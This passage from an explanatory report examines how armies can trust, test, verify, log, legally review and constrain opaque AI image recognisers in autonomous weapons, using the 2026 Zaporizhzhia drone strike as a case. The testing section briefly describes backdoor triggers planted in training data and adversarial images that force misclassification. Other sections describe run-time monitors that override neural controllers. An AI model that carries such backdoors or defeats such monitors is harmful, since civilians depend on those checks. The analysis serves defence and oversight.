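Drones that share a recogniser are also more likely than dogs to make the same mistake at once. Suppose two dogs each have a 5 per cent chance of misjudging a situation, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25 per cent. If two drones have the same error rate but use the same recogniser and see nearly the same image, when one is wrong the other usually will be too, so the chance that both are wrong stays close to 5 per cent. Sending a second drone to confirm the first one's label would therefore add very little protection.

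### Humans as handlers of opaque systems

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, develops the comparison into a proposal. Armies should stop thinking of people as users of opaque systems and treat them as handlers, who know one particular system well and answer for what it does. The proposal covers the system's whole life:

- During training, the future handlers work with the system, see the data and the mistakes it makes, and try to trick or break it.
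- During operations, they decide whether conditions are suitable and refuse to use the system if the risk to civilians is too high.
- After operations, they help technicians find faults and have a say in any retraining.

Wood argues that this produces justified trust without transparency. Wood draws on research by Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people's ideas of trust fall into four groups: reliable, capable, sincere and ethical. An opaque system that always works in varied tests and holds back when targets are unclear could qualify as capable, reliable and, in a loose sense, ethical. Wood doubts that an AI system could be sincere.

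The paper also acknowledges several limits of the comparison with dogs. Networked weapons can repeat one fault across many platforms, an enemy can poison their training data, and a single mistake may indicate a wider defect. Handlers can also become too attached, and Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a damaged robot.

Involving handlers in training would give them some of the understanding that Article 36 calls for. They might discover the effect of muddy ground by trying to make a recogniser fail, without any explanation method. But familiarity takes time and feedback. A dog's handler sees what the dog does and can correct it at once, while the handler of a one-way attack drone may never learn what it hit. A software update can also make some of the handler's experience out of date overnight.

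The number of weapons per handler is another difficulty. The ALITA air-defence system was to have two people running 64 interceptors. If all the interceptors carry the same model, a handler can get to know that model without knowing each aircraft, but someone still has to judge every place where the interceptors operate. Wood describes the proposal as a sketch and has not tested it. The paper calls for empirical research on human-machine teams with and without explanations, since explanations could either support a handler's intuition or give false reassurance.

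### Practical judgement and the decision to deploy

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, begin by saying that, other things being equal, a commander should not use an opaque system. They say the commander should prefer a deterministic system or direct human action unless the opaque system clearly improves matters.

Their exception depends on the idea that judgement is a limited resource, which fatigue and stress use up and rest restores. They imagine a commander facing a growing enemy force who can still make every important decision herself, but could not do so reliably if the enemy opened another front. In that case, if her staff and simpler systems cannot relieve her, she may hand an opaque system a limited task, such as intercepting incoming missiles, and save her judgement for decisions that need it more.

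Wood and Rebera believe that good judgement includes a sensitivity that nobody can write as rules. One example is the "naked soldier", an enemy who is bathing or enjoying the sun when someone has him in their sights. He is a legitimate target, but a person may see a reason to hold fire. A recogniser could label him correctly, but even a perfectly faithful explanation of the label would not include this reason, because it played no part in producing the label.

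The proposal has a practical weakness. The commander most likely to qualify for the exception is close to exhaustion, and assessing an unfamiliar system also takes judgement. Wood and Rebera add that someone who has delegated tasks should finish the day with almost no judgement left, since otherwise they did not need to delegate. A commander who followed this advice would have little judgement left for a surprise attack in the evening.

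The two philosophers recommend limits on where, when and how an opaque system operates, but they concede that setting those limits requires at least a basic understanding of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how serious they could be. They say that anyone without that understanding should not deploy the system. This is close to the modest requirement that the legal argument supports. Article 36 and the philosophers still disagree about whether experienced judgement can compensate for a target profile that nobody can describe, and about whether a treaty should prohibit such profiles.

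### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for a problem with machines that learn. People normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because that person can control the machine and foresee what it will do. If the machine's behaviour depends on what it has learned, the maker and operator may both be unable to foresee it, and blaming them for the result seems unfair.

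Robert Sparrow applied the problem to weapons in 2007. He concluded that if a highly autonomous weapon committed what would otherwise be a war crime, neither the programmers, the commanding officer nor the machine itself could fairly be held responsible. The programmers could not predict its choices, the officer did not control them, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow believed that a just war requires someone to be responsible for the deaths it causes, so he considered such weapons unethical to use. He was writing about machines far more independent than a drone with an image recogniser.

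Wood proposes appointing the responsible person in advance. A dog's handler knows that the dog may misbehave and considers this before removing the muzzle, and a weapon's handler should do the same. But appointment may not be enough. Moyes argues that a bureaucracy can name someone to "carry the can" even if that person never understood the system, but official accountability then no longer matches moral responsibility. Wood's proposal meets this objection only if the army gives handlers both the training and the authority to refuse that Wood describes.

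Ignorance does not always excuse people either. Someone who launches a weapon on a busy road, knowing that nobody can predict what it will attack, can be at fault for taking that risk. A criminal conviction may still be difficult, because the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge, and a commander who expected the drone to attack only trucks did not intend to attack a bus. The state remains responsible for what its armed forces do, so the gap in accountability mainly concerns individuals.

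How an explanation affects responsibility depends on when people get it. If engineers tell a commander before launch that the recogniser relies on muddy ground, the commander can foresee the mistake and becomes more responsible for it. If investigators discover this after the strike, they have found a cause, but they would need test reports and messages from before the launch to show that anyone could have known.

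### Tracking and tracing

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, adapted from a philosophical theory of when people are responsible for their actions. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires the system's behaviour to be traceable to at least one person who helped design or use it, who understands what it can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

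Suppose a commander wants to attack military trucks and spare civilians. A drone that recognises trucks by muddy ground fails the tracking condition even on days when it hits only trucks, because its choice does not depend on the facts that matter to the commander. Engineers can test for this failure without interpreting the network's internal workings, by showing the drone trucks on clean tarmac and buses on mud and checking whether its labels depend on the vehicle or the ground.

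Whether a system meets the tracing condition depends on what people know. A system with a perfectly explainable recogniser could still fail the condition if the designers understood the recogniser's weakness but the commander did not, and nobody thought it was their job to pass on the warning. A system with an opaque recogniser could meet the condition if someone knew its likely errors from testing and took responsibility for the decision to use it.

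Both conditions leave room for disagreement. Designers, commanders and governments may have different reasons, and the tracking condition does not by itself settle whose should prevail. Tracing also differs from traceability, because an army could reconstruct every step of an attack from its records and still find that no one involved had understood the weapon.

### What a log has to hold

To reconstruct the attack on the bus, investigators would need several kinds of record:

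- the original data that the recogniser received, because the picture on an operator's screen may be compressed or cropped
- the exact weights, and the software that prepared the image
- the threshold, the list of target classes and the boundaries of the search area, with the name of whoever set them
- the position and score of every object the drone detected, including those it did not attack
- the steering and detonation commands, with times and positions
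- the orders that people gave, and what they knew about civilians in the area before launch.

Without the scores the drone gave the objects it rejected, investigators could not tell whether it chose the bus over a real truck or detected no truck at all. They would need to know what information the commander had, because the law judges proportionality by the harm a commander could expect at the time rather than by the number of people who actually died.

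The log does not need to contain an explanation if investigators have the original image and the weights, because they can apply any explanation method later, including ones that did not exist at the time of the attack. They can also run experiments, such as replacing the mud in the image with tarmac. If they had only a stored heat map, they could not check it.

A drone usually has enough storage for its records. If it records ten image squares of 128 by 128 pixels every second for ten minutes, at one byte per pixel, it produces about 98 megabytes, which fits easily on a cheap memory card. But the card may not survive the explosion, and sending that much data at 10,000 bits per second would take almost 22 hours. An army could keep the weights and settings at base and have the drone send only its scores and one final image, though a drone flying in radio silence cannot send even those.

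Investigators also need to trust the log. The army that carried out the attack usually controls the records and may have a motive to change them. As a safeguard, the army can calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights and settings before launch and deposit it with an independent body. If someone later alters a file, its fingerprint will no longer match the deposited one.

### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

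Russia sent several drones against a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and one of them killed three civilians. The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men aged 41 and 48. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. The detailed public account comes from a New York Times investigation that relied on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators.

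Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, reports evidence of autonomy besides the missing antennas. The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and can run image recognition. These findings make remote control during the final approach very unlikely.

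Ukrainian experts found the unencrypted code, which showed what kinds of object to attack, and stored images of the terrain, which the drone could compare with its camera view to stay on course. It is less clear which drone this module came from. Meduza describes a module from the drone that struck the city. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* describes modules from this attack and from intact test drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* places the Nvidia computers in the wreckage of other Russian drones. All three retell the same investigation, so they do not confirm one another.

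Officials showed reporters the wreckage of two drones that had not exploded, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the civilians does not appear in the article. If the readable module came from another drone, it probably ran similar software, but engineers might have loaded different versions onto different drones during testing.

Investigators inferred the intended target from how people had prepared the drone. Its operators had directed it to the petrol station, and its software could recognise propane tanks, so the tanks there were "most likely" what it chose, according to International Business Times Australia's *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. The inference is reasonable, but a list of target classes shows only what a drone could attack, not what this one detected through its camera or whether it had chosen a tank before it crashed.

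The drone failed to clear an apartment building on its way to the tanks, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. As far as anyone outside Russia knows, a navigation failure caused the deaths, so a faithful explanation of why the recogniser labelled something a propane tank would not account for them. The drone may have followed an inaccurate terrain image, turned towards a tank too late, or been damaged on the way. Its last camera images and steering commands could show which of these happened, but the published accounts do not mention a log.

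People involved in the case describe the drone's role very differently. Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the New York Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". The Ukrainian drone expert Vadym Kushnikov, according to Digi24's *„În câțiva ani, vom trăi ca în filmul Terminatorul*, called the drone a preprogrammed tool that had learned in virtual reality to pursue certain objects. Kushnikov's description makes the human decisions easier to see. Someone chose a petrol station in a city, selected the target classes and launched an armed drone that nobody could call back.

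To judge those people, an inquiry would need evidence that the wreckage cannot contain. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, but it can become a lawful target by making an effective contribution to military action, for example by supplying army vehicles. Russian planning records would show whether the attackers had evidence of this and how many civilians they expected nearby, if anyone recorded it. Ukraine says that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May. If earlier flights had also hit buildings, whoever ordered the July attack could have foreseen this kind of crash, but the test results that would prove it are in Russia.

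## What testing and mathematical proof can establish before use

Even if an army cannot explain a recogniser's individual outputs, it can gather evidence about the recogniser's behaviour before launch. Engineers can run the recogniser many times and count its mistakes, or try to prove mathematically that it never makes a certain mistake. A legal reviewer who has to approve the weapon may have little other evidence.

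### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose a recogniser wrongly flags a civilian vehicle with probability $p$, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through $n$ trials without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is 1 in 1,000, it will get through 3,000 trials about 5 per cent of the time. Engineers who see 3,000 clean trials can therefore say, at the customary 95 per cent confidence level, that the true rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000. The general rule comes from setting the chance of a clean run to 0.05:

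$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 is minus the natural logarithm of 0.05, rounded. A claim of 1 in 10,000 needs 30,000 clean trials.

On the road in the earlier example, where 1 per cent of vehicles were targets, 90 per cent of the flags would be correct only if the recogniser wrongly flagged no more than about one in 1,000 of the other vehicles. To support a claim of that error rate, an army would have to test the recogniser on at least 3,000 civilian vehicles without a mistake, and each mistake would raise the number required.

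| Mistakes in the test | Trials needed to claim 1 in 1,000 | Trials needed to claim 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 4,750 | 47,500 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 63,000 |

Engineers who find a mistake often retrain the model and restart the test with the new version. If they do this repeatedly, a poor model can pass by luck. Suppose every version errs slightly more than once in 1,000 trials. Each has nearly a 5 per cent chance of completing 3,000 trials without an error, so the chance that at least one of 14 versions passes is about 50 per cent. A reviewer who saw only the last test report would not know about the versions that failed.

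An army can run a recogniser on 3,000 stored images in minutes, but it may not be able to afford 3,000 flights of the complete weapon. If 50 test flights all succeed, the army can claim only that no more than about 6 per cent of flights would fail.

### Which conditions the figure covers

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and take place in the conditions in which soldiers will use the weapon. A camera that films one bus at 30 frames per second produces 3,000 images in 100 seconds, but together they are little more than one trial. If the 3,000 images instead show 30 buses, all filmed on the same afternoon, the test supports a claim closer to 1 in 10 than to 1 in 1,000.

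Suppose the 3,000 trials are independent and produce no errors, but 2,970 took place on dry ground and only 30 in snow. The army can still claim an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000 for that mixture of conditions, but the 30 trials in snow support a limit of only about 1 in 10 for snow. That weaker limit is the relevant one if the unit then fights through a snowy winter. To claim 1 in 1,000 for every combination of five kinds of weather, four landscapes and three viewing angles, engineers would need 60 sets of 3,000 trials, or 180,000 trials. They would also need some idea of what the recogniser responds to, such as mud, to know which conditions to test separately.

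The rule also doesn't account for an enemy who chooses the conditions. A recogniser that errs on one image in 10,000 can err every time if the enemy discovers which image that is and paints it on a roof. Someone can also plant a hidden trigger in the training data, such as a particular marking that makes the recogniser label any image "military truck", and 30,000 ordinary test images are unlikely to contain that marking.

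### Simulated trials

Simulation makes large numbers of trials affordable. Software can generate a million road scenes overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage, such as a crowded bus driving between burning vehicles. Engineers can also change one thing at a time, such as the ground under a bus, and see whether the system labels the bus differently.

Simulated flights can also test the recogniser together with the weapon's other parts. The drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia hit a building on its way to its apparent target. Simulated flights over a city might have revealed that kind of failure, which even thousands of trials on still images would have missed.

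A million simulated trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 3 in a million, but only in the simulator's world, which contains only what its programmers thought to include. If they draw every bus with clear windows, the test will not show what happens when passengers have hung blankets behind the glass. Simulated images may also have regularities that real ones lack, such as unnaturally sharp edges where a vehicle meets the ground. A recogniser trained and tested in the same simulator can rely on these edges in both and then fail on real roads.

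Engineers can check for this by rebuilding real test scenes in the simulator. If the recogniser labels 95 per cent of the vehicles correctly in the simulated scenes but only 80 per cent in the real ones, the simulator lacks something that makes the task hard. Close agreement justifies more trust, but again only for scenes like those the engineers compared. Simulation is more reliable for finding faults than for ruling them out, because engineers can check on a test range whether a simulated failure also happens there.

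### Testing again after a change

Retraining can alter any of a model's weights, so a clean test record applies only to the version tested. Test results also depend on the camera and on the software that crops and compresses the image before the recogniser receives it.

Engineers can test each new version of a model on the same stored images to find old faults that have returned, a practice known as regression testing. The results become less informative with repetition, because engineers who keep adjusting a model until it passes the same 3,000 images are partly fitting it to those images.

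They can carry over some of the old evidence by comparing the two versions. The new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree, so

$$p_{\text{new}} \le p_{\text{old}} + d$$

where $d$ is the rate of disagreement. Suppose the old version had a clean run of 3,000 trials, and the two versions give the same label to 30,000 further images from the same conditions. Then $d$ is at most 1 in 10,000, and the new version's error rate is at most 1.1 in 1,000. Because each of the two limits could be wrong 5 per cent of the time, the combined confidence is 90 per cent. Nobody has to label the 30,000 images, which makes this much cheaper than a new test. But an update that is meant to change the model's behaviour in snow will produce disagreements in snow, and people then have to examine those images and run new trials there.

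### Proving a property for every input in a region

Formal verification can cover infinitely many inputs at once, whereas trials check one at a time. Engineers state a property, such as "the bus score stays above the truck score", and a region of inputs. A program called a solver then tries either to prove that the property holds everywhere in the region or to find a counterexample, an input that breaks it. The solver may run out of time before it does either.

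A very small network shows how this works. Its only input is the brightness $x$ of one patch, between 0 and 1. Two units compute

$$a = \max(0,\; 2x - 1), \qquad b = \max(0,\; 1 - 2x)$$

and the bus score leads the truck score by $1.5 - a - b$. The solver begins with a rough calculation. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, and if both were 1 together the lead would be −0.5, so the property might fail. The solver then splits the region at 0.5. In the lower half $a$ is zero, so the lead is at least 0.5. In the upper half $b$ is zero, and the lead is again at least 0.5. That proves the property for every brightness. If the network had 0.9 in place of 1.5, the solver would return $x = 0$ as a counterexample, because the lead there is −0.1.

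Each unit that can be either on or off in the region doubles the number of cases, so 300 such units give $2^{300}$ combinations, a number with 91 digits. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University published Reluplex, a solver that postponed splitting the problem into these cases and in practice needed only a small share of the splits. They used it on prototype networks for ACAS Xu, a system that advises drones how to avoid collisions. The prototype had 45 networks of 300 units each, with five inputs describing the positions, directions and speeds of two aircraft. One property they checked was that a network must not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching.

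This became a standard test for solvers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original calculations took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In the competition, three solvers settled all 186 problems with a limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved that the network met the stated requirement in 139 cases. In the other 47, about a quarter, they found a counterexample, which gave engineers a specific input that made the network break the requirement.

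### What solvers could handle in 2026

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eleven teams entered, up from eight a year earlier. The winning solver settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. Many of those problems involved networks with only a few thousand weights. The largest network had 138 million parameters (weights and constants), and its 18 problems covered image changes ranging from a single pixel to the whole image.

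For image recognisers, the usual property is local robustness. Engineers take an image that people have labelled and ask whether changing each pixel by up to $\varepsilon$ could alter the model's label. The winner settled 160 of 200 such problems for networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters that sort photographs into 100 classes. The winning team had proposed this set of problems and removed the easiest ones beforehand. The winner also settled 38 of 60 problems in another set, which deliberately included some that had defeated a leading solver.

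Object detectors, which locate objects as well as label them, are harder to verify. The competition used a simplified detector with a much smaller network and images of 52 by 52 pixels. The property to be verified was that at least one box drawn by the detector would still identify the right object after small changes to the image. For a weapon, verification would also need to show that the box was in the right place.

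Engineers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this makes it less accurate. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs of ten kinds of object, including trucks and cars. The last column counts only images that the network labels correctly and for which a solver proved that no permitted change alters the label.

| Permitted change per pixel, out of 255 levels | Labelled correctly | Correct and proven robust |
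|---|---|---|
| 2 levels | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 8 levels | 57.2% | 35.5% |

With the larger permitted change, the network mislabels more than 40 per cent of unaltered photographs. An army would be unlikely to accept that error rate in exchange for a guarantee against changes that a person might barely notice.

The solvers make mistakes too. Ladner and colleagues count 94 results from one solver, 58 from another and one from the winner that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. They list none for the runner-up, which its makers wrote in two months with an AI coding assistant. Solvers also usually assume exact arithmetic, while the chip in a drone rounds its results, so a proof with a very thin margin may not hold on the real hardware. The organisers hope eventually to require solvers to output proofs of their results. A reviewer could then check each proof with a separate, simpler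 program instead of trusting the solver.

### No formula for a civilian bus

Engineers could state the ACAS Xu properties because the inputs were quantities such as angle and speed. They could write "straight ahead and approaching" as a range of angles and speeds. A recogniser's inputs are brightness values, and nobody knows how to write "this is a civilian bus" as a formula over 16,384 of them. If engineers had such a formula, they could use it in place of the recogniser.

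Local robustness avoids the problem by starting from a picture that a person has already labelled. The proof then covers only pictures that differ very slightly from that one. In the earlier example of an edge, a pixel with a brightness of 10 lay beside one of 200. If the camera moves and shifts the image by one pixel, the brightness at that point changes by 190 levels. A proof that permits changes of 2 levels, or even 8, does not cover the shifted image, though a person would see the same bus.

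Researchers have tried to describe more natural changes. One set of competition problems covers slight movements of a robot's camera indoors, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A drone moves much further than that between one frame and the next.

Another approach puts a second network, which generates images, in front of the recogniser. In one set of problems, the generator draws a car at a chosen distance, and four more numbers control the surroundings. The solver can then work with five inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and check whether the recogniser's distance estimate matches the chosen distance. The proof covers every image that the generator can produce within the range of inputs checked. Engineers can determine only by testing whether those images include the cars that a real camera would see.

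Proof is more useful for the parts of a weapon that work with positions, speeds and times. Engineers might prove that a steering network never steers a drone out of its search area. But the proof assumes that the position the network receives is correct. If jamming makes the navigation receiver report a position five kilometres from the true one, the network can satisfy the proven rule for the reported position and still steer the drone into a town.

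### The legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol requires a legal review whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. A state that buys a drone from abroad therefore has to review it. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews new weapons under its own rules.

The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and asks, among other things, whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military objective. The law forbids weapons that they cannot direct this way. For a recogniser, the answer depends on error rates in the places where the army expects to use it, but the treaty sets no maximum lawful rate. A reviewer who learns that a drone mistakes no more than one bus in 1,000 for a truck still has to judge whether that is good enough, which depends on how many buses the drone will encounter.

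The treaty does not require states to publish their reviews, and no international body checks them, so outsiders rarely know what tests a reviewer saw. If the review takes place only when the weapon is finished, the reviewer may find that the supplier recorded no test results for snow and can no longer supply the earlier versions. A reviewer who joins during development can ask for snow trials while engineers can still run them.

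### Testing duties in the US directive

The 2023 version of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires testers to establish that an autonomous weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended, or else stop or request the operator's input. Its design must also keep failures rare and limit their consequences. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again. The directive does not set a number of trials or a maximum failure rate.

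Senior officials must also approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive this review when there is an urgent military need. According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision of the directive added a flowchart for these approvals but imposed no major new limits on development.

The testing rules may soon change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Department to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The deadline was 3 September, and public sources do not make clear whether the Department met it.

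The memorandum called for the Department to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to the Department to warn against shortening the time for testing and evaluation. In the same month as the memorandum, Senators Coons and Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill that would put requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons into law.

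The Department has already shortened its reviews of weapons that shoot down drones. Under a memo that Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September, legal reviewers should finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. They must also accept one another's test results to speed up approvals for commanders who face the same threat.

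Ten days may be enough to read a good test report, but not to run the missing trials. Sharing test results between bases makes sense if the bases are similar. A clean record at a desert airfield is weak evidence of how the weapon will perform at a city airport, even against the same type of drone. Much will also depend on whether the Department treats retraining as a material change, since new weights can leave the weapon's appearance, name and intended use unchanged.

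### What a reviewer can conclude about an opaque system

Testing gives stronger evidence of failure than of success. If the recogniser labels a particular image of a bus as a truck every time, the reviewer knows that this version can make that mistake, however many other trials it passes. If it passes every trial, the reviewer learns only an upper limit on its error rate, and that limit depends on how the testers selected the trials.

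The reviewer should therefore ask who selected the test images. A supplier knows which images its model handles well and may include too many of them without intending to deceive anyone. An independent team can collect its own images, keep them secret until the test, and run the final version of the model on them once. It can also use background experiments like Shaya's to check whether the model relies on shortcuts.

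An explanation could improve this process by suggesting what to test. If a heat map highlights the ground, testers can include more muddy roads. If the map is wrong, they lose some time, but they don't approve the weapon because of it. Using an unreliable method this way is safer than offering its output to a reviewer as proof that the recogniser works for the right reasons.

With enough evidence, a reviewer could approve one version of an opaque weapon for specific conditions, such as use against military vehicles on open ground, by day, without snow, and away from civilian traffic. The approval could require a new review whenever anyone changes the weights, the camera or the image-processing software. The evidence would not justify extending the approval to a town in winter where nobody has tested the weapon. The approval also depends on the weapon staying within the approved conditions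 after launch, which tests and proofs about the recogniser cannot ensure.

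## Limits and monitors that keep behaviour predictable during use

A reviewer who approves a weapon only for open ground, by day and away from civilian traffic needs some assurance that it will stay within those conditions. Commanders' limits on use and engineers' monitoring devices can provide part of that assurance, and they also restrict the consequences of a wrong label.

### Limits that commanders set

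*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, describes three ways to reduce uncertainty about what an autonomous weapon will hit, when and where. Users can restrict the weapon's settings, control its surroundings, or supervise it during the attack. According to the study, most situations will probably need all three.

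| Limit | Uncertainty it reduces | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | What kind of object the weapon may hit | It ignores useful targets that are not on the list |
| Area | Where it may strike | Enemies just outside the boundary escape |
| Duration | How much the situation can change after launch | It may run out of time before a hidden target appears |
| Number of attacks | How much harm one faulty weapon can do | A column of vehicles takes more weapons to stop |
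| No civilians present | Whether a wrong label can kill a civilian | Towns and busy roads are off limits, and warnings give up surprise |
| Supervision | Whether the attack still makes sense when it happens | It takes trained people and a radio link that an enemy can jam |

A rough calculation shows how much these limits depend on the recogniser. Suppose a drone encounters $r$ civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour, searches an area $A$ for a time $t$, and wrongly flags a share $p$ of those vehicles. If it can carry out at most $m$ attacks, then

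$$\text{expected wrong attacks} \le \min(m,\; p\,r\,A\,t)$$

If the drone searches four square kilometres for half an hour, meets five civilian vehicles per square kilometre per hour and wrongly flags 5 per cent of them, it encounters ten civilian vehicles and flags 0.5 on average. Halving both the area and the time cuts this to about 0.13. If the weather changes and the recogniser flags 60 per cent of civilian vehicles, the average for the original search rises to six. A drone with one warhead can still hit only one of them, and it can't hit any if there are none in the area, whatever the false-flag rate.

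The last of these limits is the most valuable and often the hardest to achieve. Crews of air-defence systems warn civilian ships and aircraft by radio to stay out of an area while the weapon is active. On land, armies have put fences and warning signs around minefields, but Boulanin and colleagues note that these did little to reduce the danger to civilians. The 1997 Ottawa Treaty then banned anti-personnel mines.

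Supervision is expensive in people. The study cites a formula by the researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke for the number of people needed to operate robots safely:

$$N_{\text{people}} = N_{\text{vehicles}} + N_{\text{payloads}} + 1$$

The extra person is a safety officer. The ALITA air-defence system has 64 interceptors with one payload each, so the formula gives 129 people, whereas ALITA's makers planned for two. The formula may set the number too high for interceptors that only chase other drones. An enemy can also end supervision by jamming the link, so Boulanin and colleagues advise users who expect jamming to rely more on the other limits.

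Writers on military control disagree about how far limits set in advance can replace a person's choice of target. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that a person should normally choose every target, with exceptions that governments agree on as "if-then" rules. If people have already located a military target, a program may select it and a person approve the attack. If the weapon defends an occupied site or vehicle against incoming fire, as the Phalanx gun does, a person may supervise it with the power to abort. Under the proposal, loitering, swarming and learned decision-making are all reasons for more human control. The proposal rules out any weapon that selects and attacks targets after launch without further human involvement, so it would exclude the truck-hunting drone, however small its search area.

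Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) take nearly the opposite view in *Meaningful Human Command*. They argue that the usual idea of human control assumes machines with little autonomy and commanders who micromanage them, which gives up much of the military advantage. They want commanders to treat advanced systems more like subordinates, by stating the purpose, the constraints and the acceptable risk, and leaving the method open. This works with people partly because a lieutenant can see when an order no longer fits the situation. An image recogniser can't, so commanders have to rely more on the constraints, which must be ones a machine can measure, such as a boundary or a time limit.

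### Targets that are military by nature

Some objects, such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars, are military by nature. Others become lawful targets only through their location, their use or the enemy's plans for them. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to civilian service before the weapon strikes. The ICRC wants a treaty to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature. Earlier drafts of the diplomatic text contained this restriction, but the July 2026 draft left it out.

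The restriction makes the recogniser's task easier. To attack the bus lawfully, a weapon would need to establish that it is a bus and that it is carrying soldiers now. A camera can help identify the bus, but knowing who is aboard usually depends on intelligence that may be hours old. A tank will still be a military object when the weapon arrives. Few civilian vehicles look like a tank, whereas a military truck may differ from a civilian one mainly in its paint. Some weapons, such as the radar-hunting munition, need no image recognition.

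The restriction does not eliminate recognition errors. A network that relies on muddy ground to recognise tanks could still label a tractor a tank, and the crew of a correctly identified tank may be trying to surrender. The restriction also puts an attacker at a substantial military disadvantage, because enemy armies depend on bridges, fuel depots and requisitioned lorries, and the attacker could strike these only with weapons that a person aims. It would have ruled out the propane tanks at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia as a target profile, whatever the Russian planners knew about who was using the fuel.

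### Monitors that take over the controls

A boundary on a map works only if something keeps the weapon inside it, and a run-time monitor can do this. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual design. A complicated component that nobody has fully verified steers the vehicle most of the time, while a simpler program checks its commands against the vehicle's position and speed. If a command would lead to a breach, the program replaces it with a backup manoeuvre that engineers have verified.

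The monitor has to act while the backup can still work. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It has not hit the wall, but nothing can now prevent the collision. For a quadcopter flying at speed $v$ towards the edge of its permitted area, with maximum braking $a$, a control delay $\tau$ and a position error of up to $e$, the monitor must intervene while the remaining distance $d$ still satisfies

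$$d > \frac{v^2}{2a} + v\tau + e$$

At 30 metres per second, the drone needs 90 metres to brake at 5 metres per second squared. A half-second delay adds 15 metres and the position error adds 10, for a total of 115 metres.

This calculation does not refer to trucks or buses. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers therefore do not have to verify the monitor again when they change the component it supervises. This is a great advantage for a weapon with a neural network, because the evidence about the boundary remains valid when engineers retrain the network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can also replace advance verification of the backup. In one of its case studies, neural networks provably prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the networks sometimes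 issued unsafe commands.

The US Air Force has used a monitor of this kind since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares an aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

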